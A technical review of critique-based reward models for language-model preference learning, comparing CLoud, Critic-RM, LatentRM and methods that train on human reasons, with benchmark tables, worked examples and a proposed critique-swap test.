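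Adding critiques doesn't always make a well-tuned starting model less accurate. Yu and colleagues re-created the method with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and their own preference pairs. The version with critiques scored 87.3 percent on RewardBench, compared with 86.4 percent for the plain scalar model.

The critiques also seem to contain distinctions that aren't reflected in the critic's own marks. When Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to mark each response from 0 to 10, it ranked only 6.7 percent of Reasoning pairs correctly, largely because it gave both responses the same mark, which counted as an error. Writing a critique first raised this to 36.9 percent. Adding critiques by Command R+ to the scoring head's input raised the 35B base model's score from 71.8 to 81.4 percent.

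One of Ye and colleagues' examples shows why a helpful critique may not help with ranking. All six critics comment on the preferred response to a request to brainstorm uses for a paperclip. GPT-4-Turbo's critique is the most informative. It suggests missing uses, such as ejecting a phone's SIM card, but faults the response for a lack of depth and creativity. Command R+ praises the same list as creative and practical. GPT-4-Turbo's critique would be more useful for revising the list, but Command R+'s praise points more directly to the recorded preference. Whether either critique helps with ranking depends on what the same critic wrote about the other response.

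### How many preference pairs a critique is worth

Ye and colleagues also measured how much preference data critiques can replace. A model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4-Turbo critiques did better than a plain scalar model trained on 200,000 pairs. From this they estimate that one pair with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 ordinary pairs.

The estimate applies only to the strongest critic, Command R+. With its critiques, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 pairs without critiques, a ratio of 18. The ratio was about 12 for Command R and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The ratio also depends on the amount of data. Once a model trained without critiques has many pairs, its accuracy rises slowly, so even a small gain corresponds to a huge number of extra pairs. When Ye and colleagues added Command R+ critiques to larger datasets, the advantage had nearly disappeared by 200,000 pairs.

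The comparison leaves out the cost of using the model. A developer pays for 200,000 labels once, but a reward model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's critiques needs a new critique for every response it scores.

### Better critics among trained models

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, an outside model wrote the critiques. Yu and colleagues tested critiques that reward models wrote themselves, using CriticBench, which has 3,825 questions on mathematics, common sense, code, symbolic reasoning and algorithms, with answers from 17 language models. They checked whether each critique was right about the answer and whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could use it to produce a correct answer. The table shows these results, in percent, next to RewardBench accuracy.

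| Model | Critique F1 | Correct after repair | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, text verdicts | 80.8 | 67.0 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, text verdicts | 87.0 | 72.0 | 84.1 |
| CLoud | 81.9 | 69.6 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarizing | 88.3 | 74.3 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 87.9 | 73.9 | 90.5 |

Both versions of Critic-RM write better critiques than CLoud and score responses more accurately. Yu and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the steps that filter and refine Critic-RM's critiques.

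This is only a correlation across a few models. In Critic-RM, one network writes the critiques and computes the scores, so anything that makes it better at spotting errors can improve both. For example, the method's filter removes wrong preference labels as well as poor critiques. A network with better internal representations would also give more accurate scores, even if its reward head ignored the critique.

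The table also contains exceptions. The summarizing version has slightly better critiques than the ranking version but lower RewardBench accuracy. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model beats the 70-billion-parameter one by more than six points on critique F1, yet the two are almost equal on RewardBench.

For mathematics, Critic-RM instructs the model to solve the problem before judging the answer, so the critiques may contain a solution by a 70B model. This also complicates the repair results, because an 8B model could copy that solution without learning what was wrong with the original answer.

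### When the critique is wrong but the ranking is right

A critique and its score can be only loosely connected in individual cases. Yu and colleagues give two examples in which Critic-RM ranks the responses correctly while CLoud and a plain scalar model do not. In one, the user asks why self-supervised learning is useful in natural language processing. Critic-RM gave the preferred response 0.95 and the rejected one 0.17, while CLoud gave them 0.17 and 0.27.

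Critic-RM fairly criticized the rejected response for not addressing language processing specifically. It also called the preferred response accurate, although that response misdefines catastrophic forgetting as a failure to generalize from small datasets. (The term refers to a network losing old skills as it learns new ones.) Despite this mistake, Critic-RM gave the preferred response the higher score. CLoud also noted the lack of language-processing examples in the rejected response but still scored it higher. Yu and colleagues chose these examples to show Critic-RM's advantages, so the examples can't show how often such cases occur.

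One of Ankner and colleagues' random examples, the algebra problem about the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, has a clear right answer:

$$x = \frac{2}{x} - 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^2 + x - 2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad (x+2)(x-1) = 0$$

The solutions are 1 and −2, so the answer is −2, as in the preferred response. The rejected response correctly reaches x<sup>2</sup> = 2 − x but then uses b = −1 instead of 1 in the quadratic formula. This produces 2 and −1, and the response gives −1 as the answer.

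The 70-billion-parameter CLoud model missed the mistake. Its critique of the rejected response says that the solution "correctly plugs the values" into the formula and that "The final answer, x = -1, is correct". The critique recommends substituting −1 into the original equation, which would have exposed the error, but doesn't carry out the substitution. The critique of the preferred response also describes its answer, −2, as correct. The scoring head still gave the preferred response the higher score, 0.0193 to 0.0046. The difference gives a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.504 for the correct ranking, barely above chance.

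Another possible clue is the "# Answer" heading that the critique of the wrong response objects to. The critique places it at the end of the response, but Ankner and colleagues print the response without it. Yu and colleagues found that this ending marks rejected answers throughout RewardBench's mathematics subset. People wrote most of the preferred solutions, while GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones and ended them with "# Answer". A reward model could therefore rank many of these pairs correctly without doing any mathematics.

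Yu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by rewriting the rejected responses to end in the same format as the preferred ones.

| Model | Original endings | Rewritten endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| Critic-RM, one version | 83.7% | 83.0% |
| Critic-RM, other version | 82.1% | 81.7% |

The subset has 447 pairs, so the plain model lost about 15 correct rankings and the Critic-RM versions lost two or three each. (The labels for these versions conflict between two of the paper's tables.) Critic-RM apparently relied less on the ending, although the rewrite kept every other difference between human and GPT-4 writing.

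CLoud wasn't part of this test. The algebra example shows that the 70B model had a shortcut available in both the response and its own critique, but it doesn't prove that the scoring head used it. The 8B CLoud model ranked the same pair correctly by a slightly wider margin, 0.0176, and its critique doesn't mention the heading. The margins are so small that chance could explain either ranking.

### When the scoring head disagrees with the written marks

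Lee and colleagues found similar disagreements across their held-out test set. When LatentRM's written marks ranked the worst response above the best, its scoring head often corrected the order. The scoring head of MultitaskRM, which rewards its writer for accurate marks, corrected the order much less often.

Lee and colleagues conclude that LatentRM's head uses the reasoning as evidence and doesn't simply repeat the marks. They suggest that the model's writer can focus on informative reasoning because it doesn't have to get the marks right.

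That lack of pressure also allows a less favorable explanation. LatentRM's writer may give wrong marks even on easy prompts, where the head can easily correct them, while MultitaskRM's wrong marks may come mostly from difficult prompts that any scorer would get wrong. Comparing the two heads on the same prompts would help separate these explanations. Lee and colleagues present the results only as a plot, without percentages.

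A critique with a wrong mark can also be partly right. It may correctly list a response's faults and then give an overly generous mark. The reward head may base its score on the written evaluation, or it may score the response directly without using the evaluation.

### Testing whether the scoring head uses the critique

The scoring head receives the response as well as the critique, so it may score accurately after a good critique without using it. It can also learn to discount unreliable critiques, so accurate scores after bad critiques don't show that it ignores critiques in general.

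Swapping critiques between responses would measure this directly. Take responses A and B to the same prompt, with critiques c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, and score all four combinations. Write r(A, c<sub>B</sub>) for the score of response A with the critique of B. The difference between the two normal scores, r(A, c<sub>A</sub>) − r(B, c<sub>B</sub>), then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{critique effect} = \tfrac12\big[r(A,c_A) - r(A,c_B) + r(B,c_A) - r(B,c_B)\big]$$

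$$\text{response effect} = \tfrac12\big[r(A,c_A) - r(B,c_A) + r(A,c_B) - r(B,c_B)\big]$$

Suppose response A scores 1.2 with its own critique and 0.3 with B's, while response B scores 0.7 with A's critique and −0.1 with its own. With their own critiques, A leads B by 1.3. Replacing B's critique with A's raises the score by 0.85 on average, and replacing response B with response A raises it by 0.45, so the critiques account for about two thirds of A's lead. If the head ignored the critiques, swapping them would not change the scores.

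A swapped critique may refer to details that the response doesn't contain, and that mismatch could itself lower the score. Replacing the critique with a blank or neutral text avoids this, but the head was never trained on such inputs and may score them erratically.

Editing the critiques would give more precise results. In the algebra example, a researcher could change "is correct" to "is incorrect" after x = −1, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how far the score falls. Deleting the sentence about the "# Answer" heading would test whether the model relies on that shortcut. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning would show how much the score depends on wording alone.

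The papers on CLoud, Critic-RM and LatentRM don't report tests of this kind, and neither do Ye and colleagues. The nearest experiment is by Ankner and colleagues, who trained a version of CLoud on teacher critiques. Its lower accuracy is consistent with a head that relies too much on critiques, but the training also changed the critique writer, so the experiment can't measure how much the head depends on the text.

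Zhang and colleagues' image and video model became more accurate when its scoring head was given human annotators' critiques, so that head must use them. In Liu and colleagues' version of CLoud, however, the scores barely changed with the critique. How much a head relies on critiques probably depends on the quality of the critiques it was trained on.

### Right verdicts with poor reasons

In 2026, several groups used human reasons to train text-verdict models. They started from the observation that such a model can easily pick the better of two responses for a bad reason. Suppose it finds a sound reason for a share q of pairs, always judges those correctly, and guesses on the rest. The share of its correct verdicts that have no sound reason behind them is

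$$\frac{(1-q)/2}{q + (1-q)/2} = \frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

If the model can tell which response is better on 60 percent of pairs (q = 0.6) and guesses on the rest, it is right on 80 percent of pairs, but a quarter of those correct verdicts are lucky guesses. Guessing rarely works on a mathematics problem with an open-ended answer, because there are far more than two possible answers.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences. The critique was flawed for 26 percent of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In one of the paper's examples, a model prefers the same account of the French Revolution's causes as the human annotator, but it praises the account's structure and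 describes both accounts as factually correct. The annotator had chosen it because the other account contained historical errors.

A critique counts as "flawed" here if a language model judges that it doesn't match the annotator's main points closely enough. The researchers labeled 49 critiques by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels 92 percent of the time when it used this matching method. It agreed only 73 percent of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound. Some of the flawed critiques may still contain good reasons that the annotator left out.

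These figures also suggest that a verdict is less likely to be right when the critique is flawed, meaning that it misses the annotator's main reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 82 percent of HelpSteer3 pairs, so about 21 percent of all pairs had a right verdict with a flawed critique and 18 percent had a wrong verdict. Almost all the wrong verdicts came with flawed critiques, so verdicts with flawed critiques were right only about 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. Part of this follows from the definition, since a critique that gives the annotator's main reasons will usually favor the annotator's choice.

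Wang and colleagues measured what share of the points made by humans appeared in the reasons given by each of 19 models. The best model recovered only about 40 percent. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50 percent fewer of the human points. In one example, a user asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Both models correctly chose response B. o3, the more capable model, wrote that response A exceeds the limit and never names the product, and its reasons matched three of the four human points. o3-mini listed B's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters as strengths, and none of its reasons matched a human point.

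### Whether training on human reasons raises accuracy

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* presents RM-NLHF, a training method that adds a bonus to the usual reward when the critique gives good reasons. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right verdict earns 1, plus up to 1 more if the critique matches the human reasons. For training pairs without human reasons, a separate model predicts the bonus.

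Removing the bonus lowered the accuracy of the 7B model on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The seven results average 63.4 percent with the bonus and 61.6 without it. (The paper gives an average of 64.8 for the full method, which doesn't match its own results.) Also giving the bonus to critiques with wrong verdicts reduced the average to 62.8.

The critiques also became more useful for repairing answers. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers to programming problems using only the critiques. After revision, 87.2 percent of the answers were correct when the critiques came from the model trained on human reasons, and 82.3 percent when they came from the model trained on verdicts alone. The same reward model selected the answers to revise in both cases, so the gain came from the critiques.

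Wang and colleagues' combined reward for verdicts and reasons provides the cleanest comparison, because they kept the rest of the training the same.

| Model and test | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| 30B, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| 14B, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| 30B, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The gains are largest on JudgeBench, where a model has to check factual and logical claims in detail. Wang and colleagues also used the 30B models as reward models in RLHF. On creative-writing prompts, the language model trained with the reward model that learned from reasons scored 69.1 percent, and the one trained with the reward model that learned from verdicts alone scored 62.0 percent.

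Rewarding the reasons alone failed because nothing in the reward connected them to the verdict, so the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Good reasons therefore don't guarantee good verdicts, even when one model writes both in the same text.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to get more from a small number of human explanations. They used 60,000 preference pairs, of which only 12,000 came with human reasons. From these, one helper model learns to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another helper then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's quality is

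$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique with two matched points, one missing point and one incorrect point scores 4/7, or 0.57. If both faulty points were missing instead, it would score 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of q. When every sampled verdict on a pair is wrong, the model revises one of its critiques using the labeled points but without seeing the right answer. If the new verdict is correct, the revised critique becomes a training example.

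Li and colleagues tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks. With both models, it consistently did better than RM-NLHF and training on verdicts alone. Rewarding better critiques can't explain all of this advantage, because the revision step also lets the model learn from pairs it would otherwise have failed completely. A much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, also turned the human reasons into key points.

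### How far this carries over to a scoring head

These experiments show that human reasons can improve the accuracy of models that give their verdicts as text. They could plausibly do the same for a scoring head, but this is less certain and should depend on how the critique writer learns.

LatentRM is closest to the text-verdict models because it also rewards critiques for the outcome, regardless of the quality of their reasons, so a bonus for matching human reasons could help it in the same way. CLoud and Critic-RM never reward a critique for reaching the right outcome by luck, but they can learn poor reasons from the critiques they imitate. The natural remedy would be better examples.

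Zhang and colleagues' image and video model, which has a scoring head, provides some direct evidence that better critiques improve scores. Expanding the annotators' terse reasons raised its accuracy. But the gain was only about ten of the 170 test pairs, and both the scoring head and the part of the model that writes critiques were trained on the better critiques.

Training on human reasons might also improve the scoring head through the network it shares with the critique writer, without making the head use the critique more. A swap test before and after this training could separate the two effects. If the gain came from the critiques, the head's accuracy should fall back when it reads the old writer's critiques, while a gain from the shared network would mostly remain.
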